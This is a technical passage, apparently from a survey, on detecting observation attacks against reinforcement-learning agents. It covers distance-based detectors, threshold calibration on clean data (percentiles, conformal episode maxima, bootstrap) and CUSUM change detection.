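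Zhang and colleagues fit a separate mean and covariance for each action. In their 12 adversarial tests, the full Mahalanobis distance averaged 95%, only two points more than standardizing alone. They also tried a robust variant, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data so that a few contaminated samples have little effect. It averaged 95% as well.

A single centroid fails when normal behaviour has several separate forms. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle equally often on the left, at x = −1, and on the right, at x = 1. The centroid is then at x = 0, inside the obstacle, so a collision there scores 0 while every normal path scores 1. With one centroid for each side and the distance to the nearest one as the score, the normal paths score 0 and the collision scores 1.

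Kernel density estimation takes the use of many centroids to the extreme by making every clean sample a reference point. It places a small bump of probability on each sample and gives high scores to places where the total is low. In Mittag and colleagues' tests on nine LunarLander faults, its average AUROC was 0.730, compared with 0.649 for the Mahalanobis distance. This fits the argument for many centroids, but the tests covered only one environment and no attacks.

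Another option is to skip clustering and average the distances to the few nearest stored samples. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compare scores of this kind with the Mahalanobis and nearest-centroid distances. Both study failures of robots controlled by models that take images and written instructions. Both also use examples of failure, so a score rises when the robot's internal features are far from past successes and close to past failures, but a defender who has never seen the attack has no such examples.

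### DEEDEE: two features from a short window

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, summarize the recent past instead of a single transition. Their abstract describes an episode mean and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. The algorithm they set out in detail works differently, with a window of the last ten steps and a separate calculation for each reading:

1. Compute the mean of the ten values.
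2. Compute the similarity of the last value to the other nine, k = s·exp(−D/σ²), where D is the sum of their squared differences from the last value. Here s is a scale factor, set to 1.5, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Pass both features to an isolation forest fitted to earlier windows of the same reading. An isolation forest divides data with random cuts and gives a high score to points that a few cuts can separate from the rest.
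4. Average the scores over all readings.

The two features complement each other. Suppose nine values are equal and the last is 0.025 higher. The mean rises by only 0.0025, but with σ = 0.1 the similarity falls from 1.5 to 0.85. If the false shift continues for ten steps, all ten values have shifted equally, so the similarity returns to 1.5, but the mean is off by the full 0.025. DEEDEE may therefore detect a constant shift that the centroid distance detects only at its first step, provided the new level is unusual for that reading. With σ = 1, the initial jump lowers the similarity only to 1.49, so DEEDEE also depends on scale.

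DEEDEE's main advantage is speed. It trained in about two seconds on 45 episodes of 100 steps, while DEXTER, which extracts 794 features from each window of a reading, took 20 minutes. In 24 tests with time-correlated noise in cart-pole and Reacher (a simulated robot arm), DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 and tied in one.

The results for Pusher, another robot-arm task, are harder to interpret. DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten tests, whether the disturbance was minor or severe. Aljaafari and colleagues compared scores before and after onset within the same episode, so ordinary drift may explain some of this apparent success. They did not test attacks, and they list deliberately deceptive anomalies as future work.

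DEEDEE ignores actions, and a brief falsification has little effect on a ten-step mean. Averaging over readings can also hide an attack on one of them. If the agent has 45 readings, increasing one reading's score by 0.45 raises the overall score by 0.01.

### Unvisited regions, high dimensions and images

Clean data cover only the states the policy visited. If a deployed agent takes a harmless but unfamiliar route, the nearest centroid may be far away, and the score will rise. The same effect causes the false alarms, described earlier, that follow a multi-objective attack. Majadas and colleagues suggest exploring more when collecting clean data. This should reduce such alarms, but it spreads the same number of centroids over a larger region, so the typical clean distance grows. It can also make the aftermath of an attack look more normal.

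The Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, gives low scores to any unfamiliar region inside its ellipse, whether the region is harmless or, like the obstacle above, dangerous. DEEDEE can miss an unfamiliar combination of readings if each reading looks normal on its own.

Centroid distance is less sensitive to attacks in high dimensions because small, normal deviations add up. Suppose every number in a transition normally differs from its centroid by 0.01, and an attacker shifts one of them by 0.05. With six numbers, the typical distance more than doubles, from 0.024 to 0.056. With 90 numbers, it rises only 13%, from 0.095 to 0.107. Adding clusters also helps less in high dimensions. Going from 32 clusters to 128 cuts the typical clean distance to a third in mountain car, but going from 32 to 256 only halves it in the higher-dimensional Acrobot.

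Compressing the data with principal component analysis (PCA), a common response, can remove the evidence the detector needs. PCA keeps the directions in which clean data vary most. In mountain car, a false position shows up most clearly in the direction in which clean transitions do not vary at all, and PCA discards that direction first.

The problem is worse with images, because ordinary movement can change raw pixels far more than an attack does. If an attacker changes every pixel of an 84×84 image by 1% of its range, the image moves by a distance of 0.84. If a white object of 20 pixels moves to a new place on a black background, 40 pixels change completely and the distance is 6.3. Designers therefore measure distances between features from a trained network instead.

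*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector of this type on robots that had learned from human demonstrations. The detector compresses image features with PCA and measures the distance to the nearest of 64 centroids. In simulation, it ranked among the three most accurate of nine scores in 3 of 16 comparisons and never came first. A score based on a learned model of the data's density reached the top three in 11. The gap was smaller on real robots, where there was much less data: the centroid distance reached the top three in 7 of 12 comparisons and the density score in 9. These results are only indirect evidence about Majadas and colleagues' method, because the tests involved task failures instead of attacks and the detector used observations instead of whole transitions.

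The choice of features also limits what a detector can catch. In Breakout, Zhang and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector was 95.3% accurate on the stronger adversarial changes but 50.4% accurate, about chance, on images from a different game, Asterix. The features came from the last layer before the agent chooses its action. An attack meant to alter that choice has to change those features, whereas an image from another game may leave them within their normal range. The robust variant reached 90.6% on the Asterix images, so the features contained some evidence that the ordinary version missed.

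## Setting the threshold from clean data

To turn a score into an alarm, the designer must choose a threshold. For safety-critical systems, Majadas and colleagues reject the method of collecting attacks and picking the threshold that best separates their scores from those of clean steps. A single attack could be disastrous, so the operator cannot wait for enough of them to arrive.

Simulating attacks avoids the wait for real ones, but the threshold then depends on which attacks the designer thought of. Suppose clean scores stay below 3 and the simulated attacks score about 10. Thresholds of 4 and 9 both separate them perfectly, but a threshold of 9 misses a weaker attack that scores 5.

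Clean data can be used to estimate how often a threshold will raise a false alarm, because that rate does not depend on the attack. The designer can therefore decide how many false alarms are tolerable and set the threshold as low as that limit allows. Clean data cannot, however, be used to estimate how many attacks that threshold will miss.

### The cluster radius

Majadas and colleagues give each cluster its own threshold, which they call its radius:

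βᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ d(τⱼ, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the centroid of cluster i, nᵢ is the number of clean transitions in the cluster, and the sum runs over those transitions. If the distance to the nearest centroid exceeds that cluster's β, the detector raises an alarm and the agent stops.

The radius is the mean distance of the cluster's members from the centroid, so many members lie outside it. If the distances follow an exponential distribution, 37% (e⁻¹) exceed the mean. If they follow a Rayleigh distribution, which describes distances from the centre of a round, two-dimensional normal cloud, 46% (e^(−π/4)) do. If steps are independent, the first false alarm would come after an average of 2.7 steps in the exponential case and 2.2 in the Rayleigh case. An agent that stops at the first crossing would therefore typically halt within about three clean steps, though an episode of a task such as mountain car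 can last 200.

Real distances may follow neither distribution. If 95 of a cluster's 100 members are 0.1 from the centroid and the other five are 1.0 away, the mean is 0.145 and only 5% exceed it. That would still produce about ten false alarms in 200 steps. The share is likely to be higher for new clean transitions, since they tend to lie further from the centroid than the training data.

Majadas and colleagues report accuracies between 0.61 and 1.00 for this rule with 1,024 clusters, but they don't report a false-alarm rate. The lowest accuracy is for the uniform attack in mountain car. If accuracy here means the share of attacked steps that the detector flagged, 61% is not far above the 37% to 46% of clean steps that the same rule might flag.

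A radius of zero causes a different problem. In the grid, the distortion is zero from 512 clusters onwards, so every β is zero, and any transition that differs at all from the recorded ones triggers an alarm. This works if the clean data contain every legitimate move. But Majadas and colleagues describe their grid as stochastic, so the data might miss a rare legitimate move, and the agent would stop the first time that move occurred. A rounding error in a centroid could also set off the alarm.

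A cluster with only one member also has a radius of zero, in any environment. With 25,000 transitions and 1,024 clusters, the average cluster has 24 members, but places the agent rarely visits may well have clusters of one.

The radius is more useful as a unit. Dividing each distance by its cluster's radius, with a small minimum radius to avoid dividing by zero, puts tight and loose clusters on the same scale, so the designer can choose one threshold for the ratio. To flag one clean step in 1,000, that threshold would have to be 6.9 if distances were exponentially distributed and 3.0 if they followed a Rayleigh distribution. Because the right threshold depends so much on the shape of the distribution, measuring it on clean data is safer than deriving it from an assumed shape.

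### Percentiles and repeated testing

The simplest measured threshold is a high percentile of the scores in a calibration set. To flag 5% of clean steps, the designer scores every step in the set and takes the 95th percentile. These scores must come from episodes that were not used to fit the detector.

Mittag and colleagues used this rule when they compared fifteen detectors. For each policy, they recorded 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to learn how clean scores change during an episode, 20 to set the thresholds, and 20 for testing. At the 95th percentile, fourteen of the detectors flagged between 4.7% and 5.1% of the steps in clean episodes, close to the intended 5%.

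A false-alarm rate of 5% per step is far too high for an alarm that stops the agent. In a clean episode of 500 steps, the alarm would go off on 25 steps on average, even if the false alarms came in clusters. If the steps were independent, the chance of finishing the episode without an alarm would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one in 100 billion.

Suppose the operator will accept a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes. With independent steps, the rate per step, p, must satisfy

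1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.01

which gives p ≈ 0.00002, or one step in 50,000. The designer needs at least about 50,000 clean steps, or 100 full episodes, to find the corresponding threshold, because a smaller set would probably contain no step that extreme.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests and gives almost the same answer, 0.01/500 = 0.00002. It keeps the episode rate at or below 1% even when steps depend on each other, but the threshold is then usually higher than necessary. Neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, so there are far fewer than 500 separate chances of a false alarm in 500 steps.

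The table shows what different thresholds would do if clean scores were independent and exponential with a mean of 1.

| Rule | Threshold | Clean steps above it | False-alarm steps per 500 | Clean episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 37% | 184 | Practically all |
| 95th percentile | 3.0 | 5% | 25 | Practically all |
| 99th percentile | 4.6 | 1% | 5 | 99% |
| 99.9th percentile | 6.9 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
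| 1% of episodes | 10.8 | 0.002% | 0.01 | 1% |

The strictest threshold misses an attack that raises the score to 8, but all the others catch it. Rules that accumulate evidence over several steps, such as CUSUM, can recover some of this sensitivity. Designers often calibrate these rules to a chosen average run length instead.

### The maximum clean score

Another rule sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set. Mittag and colleagues used this rule in *OOD-RL-Bench* for PEDM, the group of dynamics models described earlier. Of the eight detectors, PEDM was best at ranking faulty steps but slowest to raise an alarm.

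The rule is slow to detect an attack because the attack's score has to exceed the highest score in all the clean data. One sensor glitch or awkward landing can raise the threshold for every other step. The threshold also tends to rise as the designer collects more clean data, so data that should improve the detector make it less sensitive. For the exponential score in the table, the expected maximum is 7.5 after 1,000 independent steps, 9.8 after 10,000 and 12.1 after 100,000.

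Setting the threshold at the highest score in the clean episodes gives a known false-alarm rate. If the designer records n clean episodes and the next clean episode comes from the same conditions, each of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new episode therefore exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% for 20 recorded episodes and 0.5% for 200. The operator should choose the false-alarm rate, but under this rule the number of recorded episodes determines it.

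### One maximum per episode

A small change to the rule lets the operator choose the rate:

1. Choose α, the share of clean episodes in which a false alarm is acceptable.
2. Score n clean calibration episodes and keep only the highest score from each.
3. Sort these n maxima and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. In deployment, raise an alarm at the first step whose score exceeds the threshold.

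This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use ranks in a calibration set to give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. The maximum from a new clean episode is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration maxima. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α and, if no two maxima are equal, more than α − 1/(n + 1). *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that may fail at a task.

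With 100 episodes and α = 5%, k is 96. A new maximum has 101 possible ranks, and five of them lie above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 5/101, or 4.95%.

With 20 episodes and α = 1%, k is 21, but there are only 20 maxima to choose from. A 1% rate requires at least 99 calibration episodes. At 500 steps each, that is 49,500 steps, almost the same number as in the earlier calculation, but this rule does not require the steps within an episode to be independent.

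The n + 1 in the formula matters when there are few episodes. Suppose a designer with 20 clean episodes wants a 10% false-alarm rate and uses the 18th-smallest of the 20 episode maxima as the threshold. A new clean episode exceeds it with probability 3/21, or 14%. The formula gives the 19th-smallest instead, which lowers the probability to 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction from a related rule, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses an empirical quantile, setting a constant threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the episode maxima.

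The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have recorded, so any particular set may give a threshold that is too low. With 20 episodes and the threshold at the highest episode maximum, the false-alarm rate averages 4.8%, but the true rate has a 12% chance of being above 10%. With 100 episodes and the threshold at the 96th-lowest episode maximum, the average is about the same, but the chance of a rate above 10% falls to about 2%.

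The guarantee also requires the calibration episodes and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Episodes that start afresh under the same conditions meet this requirement, but steps within an episode generally do not, since each depends on the ones before it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that keeping one number per episode solves this problem, because only whole episodes then have to be exchangeable. The paper also cautions that the guarantee does not strictly hold if the hardware wears, the sensors drift, or the environment or the operators' behaviour changes.

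That detector smooths the scores over 50 samples, giving the most weight to recent ones, before taking the maximum. This reduces the effect of a brief glitch in the clean data on the threshold, but also the effect of a brief attack on the score. Calibration must use the same smoothing as deployment.

An attack detector should be calibrated on all kinds of clean episodes in their usual proportion, including any in which the agent crashes without interference. Otherwise, the detector may report an ordinary crash as an attack. The robot studies instead calibrate only on successful episodes, because their detectors are supposed to raise an alarm when the robot fails. The guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, for example, covers a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, provided the run is no longer than the maximum length allowed for.

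The same guarantee also depends on episode length. A longer episode has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold calibrated on 200-step episodes will raise too many false alarms in 500-step episodes.

The main drawback of this rule is lower sensitivity. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a constant threshold based on episode maxima as simple but conservative. Mittag and colleagues' comparison of fifteen detectors gives a rough idea of how much the rule may delay detection. DEXTER, whose threshold is based on individual steps, had a mean delay of 46.4 steps and flagged 4.9% of clean steps. DEXTER+C, which accumulates DEXTER's scores with a CUSUM rule and bases its threshold on episode maxima, had a mean delay of 131.8 steps and flagged 4.2% of clean steps. The two detectors also differ in their scores, so the threshold may explain only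 part of the extra delay. Their clean-alarm rates are probably close because a running total that crosses the threshold tends to stay above it for many steps.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate per episode produces about ten false alarms a day in a system that runs 1,000 episodes daily. The operator should set α based on how many alarms staff can investigate.

### Scores that rise within an episode

Clean scores often change in a regular way during an episode. Mittag and colleagues note that a learned model's errors typically grow late in an episode, particularly near its end or when the agent makes contact with something. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one detector's scores rose so much in clean runs that they separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

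A constant threshold works badly when the clean score changes over the episode. Suppose the clean score averages 1.0 early in the episode, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 3.0 near the end, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 4.5 is three standard deviations above the late average. An early attack that raises the score to 2.5 is 7.5 standard deviations above the early average but remains well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 to catch it would flag most clean steps near the end.

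The remedy is to compare each score with clean scores from the same time step:

zₜ = |sₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores at step t. In the example, the early attack gets a z of 7.5, while a clean step near the end with a score of 3.5 gets a z of only 1. Mittag and colleagues estimated μ(t) and σ(t) from 20 clean episodes reserved for this purpose. They took the absolute value because some faults lower the score instead of raising it.

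They tested this calibration on their own detector with faults of medium severity. Calibrating per time step shortened the detection delay by 16.4 steps (95% interval 12.6 to 20.6) compared with using one mean and standard deviation for the whole episode. It barely improved the ranking of the scores, raising the AUROC by only 0.009. The faults did not include deliberate attacks, but calibrating per time step should also speed up detection of an attack early in an episode, for the same reason.

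A percentile of z still controls only the rate per step. To control the rate per episode, the designer can combine both ideas:

1. Use one group of clean episodes to estimate μ(t) and σ(t).
2. For each episode in a second group, find the largest value of (sₜ − μ(t))/σ(t).
3. Set h at the conformal quantile of these maxima, using the formula for k given earlier.
4. In deployment, raise an alarm when sₜ exceeds μ(t) + h·σ(t).

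The threshold now follows the usual course of the clean score. If episodes are exchangeable, the chance of any alarm in a clean episode is still at most α. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses this type of rule to detect robot failures and reports results averaged over α values of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. These values may suit a laboratory comparison, but an operator would rarely accept false alarms in one in five clean episodes.

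Calibrating per time step assumes that episodes reach the same stage of the task at roughly the same step. If one lander touches down at step 180 and another at step 260, the mean at step 200 combines scores from a lander on the ground and one still in flight. A harmless delay can then look suspicious. Episodes that end early also leave few clean scores for estimating μ(t) and σ(t) at late steps. Pooling neighbouring steps helps with this shortage. For tasks with clear stages, the designer could calibrate by stage instead, provided an attacker cannot easily falsify the reading that identifies the stage.

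### Clean data that change with the seasons

Some changes last much longer than an episode. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studies an agent that charges and discharges a battery in a simulated residential building. The simulator, CityLearn, uses recorded California data on weather, solar generation and electricity demand. One episode covers a year in hourly steps.

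One study measured how much clean data differ among themselves before testing whether attacked observations could pass for clean ones. It used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Consecutive months, weeks and even days often failed the test, although nobody had attacked the agent. Splitting the year into odd and even hours did not produce matching samples either.

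The method that worked put 12 randomly chosen hours from each day in one sample and the remaining 12 in the other. Repeating this for 100 pairs of samples gave a range of normal test results to compare with the results under attack.

This suited their purpose because they had the clean and attacked versions of the same year, but a defender has only past data. If a designer fits a detector on half the hours of each day and calibrates it on the other half, the two halves will match because they come from the same days. The false-alarm rate will look right, but this doesn't show what it will be next month. For a realistic check, the designer has to calibrate on one period and test on a later one.

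Year-long episodes also make the episode maximum impractical as a calibration rule, because collecting 99 episodes would take 99 years. The designer has to use a shorter unit, such as a day, but January days and July days are not exchangeable, so a threshold calibrated in winter is not guaranteed to hold in summer.

One answer is to set a separate threshold for each season, or for each combination of season and time of day. Each group then needs enough data, and a single year provides only one example of each season. Another is to score the difference between each reading and the value expected for that hour and outdoor temperature, which removes the predictable variation. This fails if the attacker can also falsify the outdoor temperature.

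A third option is to keep updating the threshold from recent data, which allows for gradual changes such as the spread of electric cars and shifts in local weather, both mentioned by Broda-Milian and colleagues. Like rescaling the readings during deployment, this also lets a patient attacker slowly shift what counts as normal. Checking each batch of new data against an independent sensor before using it would reduce this risk.

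Leaving the threshold unchanged is also risky. Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that people may start to ignore a detector with a high false-positive rate. After a summer of false alarms, an operator may ignore the first real one too.

### Falling rewards and long runs

A monitor may repeat several tests while an agent runs for many consecutive episodes. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a way to set the threshold for this situation. Its monitor uses only rewards to detect a fall in the agent's performance.

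They begin with a set of reference episodes from the fixed, trained agent. Rewards at different steps can have very different variances, and in HalfCheetah they remain correlated over hundreds of steps. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat an episode of T steps as one vector of T rewards and estimate its mean, μ, and covariance matrix, Σ. Their first statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards, X:

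s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a vector of ones. If rewards at different steps are uncorrelated, each one's weight is simply one divided by its variance, so the steady rewards count most. The monitor raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more, provided the rewards are normally distributed and all fall by the same amount. They call it the uniform degradation test.

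For example, suppose two uncorrelated rewards have variances of 1 and 100, and both fall by 1. Their plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the change is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1.005, so the change is about one standard deviation, roughly five times as large.

A second version, the partial degradation test, allows for a fall in rewards at only some steps. It transforms the rewards to Σ⁻¹(X − μ) and sums only the lowest values. A third, the mixed test, runs the partial test alongside a test of the plain mean and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a change in several means at once.

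In HalfCheetah, where an episode has 1,000 steps, the monitor ran its tests 40 times per episode, each time over both the last 5 episodes and the last 50. A run of 50 episodes therefore involved 4,000 tests for each statistic. The Bonferroni correction for a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole run would allow each test a rate of 0.00125%, which is much too strict because consecutive tests use almost the same data.

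Greenberg and Mannor instead simulate the whole monitoring process from clean data. Their method, called BFAR, is a bootstrap, which means that it draws repeatedly from recorded data to imitate new data:

1. Draw whole reference episodes at random, with replacement, and join them into one long clean run. Include enough extra episodes at the start to fill the longest look-back period.
2. Carry out every test that the monitor would perform during this run. Convert each result to a p-value, the probability of a result at least that low in clean data.
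3. Keep the smallest p-value from the run.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. For a 5% false-alarm rate, set the threshold at the 5% quantile of the smallest p-values.

About 5% of the simulated clean runs would then raise an alarm, by design. Drawing whole episodes rather than single steps preserves the correlations between rewards within each episode. Keeping the smallest p-value from each run works like keeping the highest score from each episode, but it covers a longer period and any number of tests.

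If the p-values also come from B simulations, none can be lower than 1/(B + 1). When more than 5% of the clean runs reach that minimum, the threshold equals that minimum. No p-value can then fall below the threshold, so the monitor will never raise an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor recommend checking for this and, if necessary, using more simulations or accepting a higher false-alarm rate.

The experiments used 3,000 reference episodes for Pendulum, 10,000 for HalfCheetah and 5,000 for Humanoid. The target was a false alarm in 5% of runs. Each run lasted 50 episodes in HalfCheetah, where the target works out to about 0.1% per episode, and 30 in the other two environments. In 100 new clean runs per environment, the false-alarm rates were close to 5% for every test, although the rewards were neither independent nor normal.

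The new tests also detected many changes that the standard ones missed. When the penalty on control actions increased, the new tests raised an alarm in every run in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, a test of the plain mean missed even a tripling of the penalty. Using two look-back periods helped in HalfCheetah, where the short one quickly detected a 30% rise in the penalty, but only the long one had enough data to detect a 10% rise.

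The weighting can also backfire. With a longer pole in Pendulum, some rewards fell while the steadiest ones, which carry the most weight, rose slightly. The uniform and partial tests did poorly on this change. Only the mixed test worked for every change the researchers tried.

None of these changes was an attack. However, Greenberg and Mannor note that BFAR applies to any episodic signal, not just rewards, so a designer could use it to set a threshold for the distance to the nearest centroid.

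The amount of reference data would then matter more, because a centroid detector may raise an alarm over one extreme step, and resampling cannot produce a step more extreme than any in the recorded episodes. Greenberg and Mannor found that 300 reference episodes gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah, but their tests combine many rewards. With 300 episodes and runs of 50, the most extreme recorded episode appears in about 15% of the simulated runs, so a threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate would sit at that episode's highest score. A new clean run of 50 episodes would exceed that threshold 14% of the time. Reaching 5% would take about 1,000 reference episodes. An ordinary computer is enough for BFAR, which runs only once, before deployment, and took about 30 minutes per environment and statistic on one processor core.

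### A calibration checklist

1. **Fix everything first.** Freeze the policy, the centroids, the scaling of the readings and any smoothing before setting the threshold.
2. **Choose the false-alarm rate.** Decide how many false alarms per day the operator can investigate, and convert this to a rate per episode. Do this before looking at the scores.
3. **Check that there are enough episodes.** A rate of α per episode requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration episodes, which means 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. More will make the threshold more reliable.
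4. **Cover normal operation.** Include ordinary failures, unusual starting positions, sensor noise and every season or operating mode in which the agent will run.
5. **Split by whole episodes.** Use separate episodes to fit the detector, estimate the time profile, set the threshold and test the result. If conditions change over the year, take the test episodes from a later period.
6. **Plot clean scores against time.** If they rise or fall in a regular way, calibrate per time step or per stage of the task.
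7. **Calibrate the rule that will run.** If the first crossing stops the agent, use the highest score in each clean episode. If the alarm depends on several tests or many episodes, simulate the whole procedure.
8. **Count false alarms on the test episodes.** Report the rate per step and per episode. No alarms in 20 clean episodes is weak evidence, because a detector with a true rate of 13% would achieve this about 6% of the time.
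9. **Record what the threshold applies to.** Note the policy version, the sensors, the dates and the maximum episode length.
10. **Recalibrate after every policy update.** A new policy may visit different states, or the same ones at different times, so the old centroids, time profile and threshold may all be wrong. Collect new clean data, refit the detector and then reset the threshold. Mittag and colleagues did this separately for all ten policies in each environment, although they had trained the ten with the same method and changed only the random seed. Replacing a sensor or changing the agent's hardware calls for the same procedure.

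## Accumulating evidence over time

A threshold strict enough to interrupt only 1% of clean episodes will miss an attack that raises every score moderately. One moderately high score means little, but twenty in a row would be very unlikely in clean data. A detector can detect such an attack by combining the scores from several steps before comparing the result with a threshold.

The examples below use standardized scores, z = (s − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score s on clean data. The average of z is 0 on clean data, and a shift of one standard deviation means that it is 1 under attack. Unless noted otherwise, steps are independent and z follows a normal distribution.

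### Single crossings, averages and counts

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, it has the best chance of detecting a change at the step when it happens. However, it doesn't use scores from earlier steps. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, if an attack shifts the score by one standard deviation, the score crosses the threshold on only 2.3% of steps, so the alarm takes 44 steps on average.

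A moving average reduces noise. The mean of nine independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/3, so a threshold three standard deviations above the clean mean falls from 3 to 1. Once all nine scores come from the attack, their average exceeds 1 about half the time. However, averaging slows the response to large, brief attacks. A shift of 4 that lasts a single step would usually cross the single-step threshold, but it raises the nine-step average by only 0.44.

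Mittag and colleagues measured this trade-off on six simulated tasks with faults of medium severity. Their detector averages its most recent calibrated scores. Averaging the last 20 scores instead of using only the latest raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but also increased the mean detection delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

The comparison probably makes the unsmoothed score look better than it is. Both versions flagged about 5% of clean steps, but smoothing clusters false alarms, while an unsmoothed score tends to scatter them. If the unsmoothed score's false alarms were independent, one would occur every 20 steps on average, and any that fell after onset would count as a detection. At equal false-alarm rates per episode, the gap in delay might be smaller or even reversed.

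Another option is to count how many steps in a window score above a low threshold. Suppose 5% of clean steps do, and the alarm requires at least four in ten steps. A clean window then has a 0.1% chance of triggering the alarm. If an attack raises the rate to 50%, an attacked window has an 83% chance. The count ignores how far each score exceeds the threshold, so a single glitch can't trigger the alarm, however large it is, but the method also loses the extra evidence in very high scores.

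Averages and counts both require a window length, and the best length depends on the size of the attack. CUSUM does not need a preset window, because the data determine how far back it accumulates evidence.

### Deriving CUSUM

Let f₀ be the distribution of the score in clean data and f₁ its distribution under attack. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is

ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

Let f₀ and f₁ be the probability densities of an observation x in clean data and under attack. The log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) is positive if x is more likely under attack and negative if x is more likely in clean data. Its average is −D(f₀‖f₁) before the attack starts and D(f₁‖f₀) afterwards, where D is the KL divergence. A running sum of ℓ therefore tends to fall before the attack starts and rise afterwards.

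If the attack began at step j, the evidence for it by step n is ℓ(x_j) + … + ℓ(x_n). The detector doesn't know j, so it uses whichever starting step gives the largest sum:

Wₙ = max over j of [ℓ(x_j) + … + ℓ(xₙ)]

with 0 as the minimum, for the case in which no starting step gives a positive sum. The best sum ending at step n either extends the best sum ending at step n − 1 or starts again from zero. The detector therefore needs to store only one number:

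Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold.

For a normally distributed score that shifts by δ standard deviations, ℓ(z) = δ(z − δ/2). Apart from the constant factor δ, the rule adds up how far each score exceeds δ/2, the midpoint between the clean mean and the attacked mean.

A defender who has never seen the attack doesn't know f₁ or δ. The usual substitute keeps the clean mean as a reference and subtracts a fixed allowance, called the slack, κ:

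Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (sₜ − μ)/σ − κ)

The designer sets κ to half the smallest shift worth detecting. If an attack could also lower the score, a second sum with the sign of (sₜ − μ) reversed detects the drop.

The table traces ten steps with κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The attack starts at step 5.

| Step | z | z − κ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
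| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 (onset) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 (alarm) |

The delay is five steps. No single score exceeded 2.1, so a Shewhart chart with a threshold of 3 would not have raised an alarm. The sum was last zero at step 4, which suggests that the attack began at step 5. An operator can use that estimate to decide which of the agent's recent actions to review.

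### Optimality and the limit on delay

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 for factory inspection but did not prove that it was the best possible rule. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that, under his worst-case measure of delay, the ratio between CUSUM's delay and the smallest possible delay approaches 1 as the required average run length grows without limit. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for this kind of problem.

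In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any average run length. His proof covers a slightly different recursion, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁) + ℓ(xₙ), but it raises the alarm at the same step as CUSUM when the threshold is positive. These results assume independent steps, known distributions f₀ and f₁, and a change that lasts.

The same theory gives an approximate lower limit on delay for any detector:

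delay ≳ ln(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each step after onset adds an average of D units of evidence, and a detector must collect ln(average run length) units to keep false alarms that far apart.

For a normal score that shifts by δ standard deviations, the divergence D is δ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 per step. With an average run length of 10,000, the limit on delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 steps. Halving the shift quadruples this to about 74 steps. Raising the average run length a hundredfold, to a million, adds only about nine steps to the original 18. Improving the score therefore usually shortens the delay more than loosening the threshold.

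CUSUM takes longer to detect an attack if the slack doesn't match it. For normal scores, Itkin's more general formula replaces D with 2κ(δ − κ). If δ is 1, detection takes the 18 steps above with a slack of 0.5, about 25 with 0.25 or 0.75, and about 51 with 0.9. With a slack of 1 or more, the sum no longer rises steadily after onset, so the alarm depends on chance.

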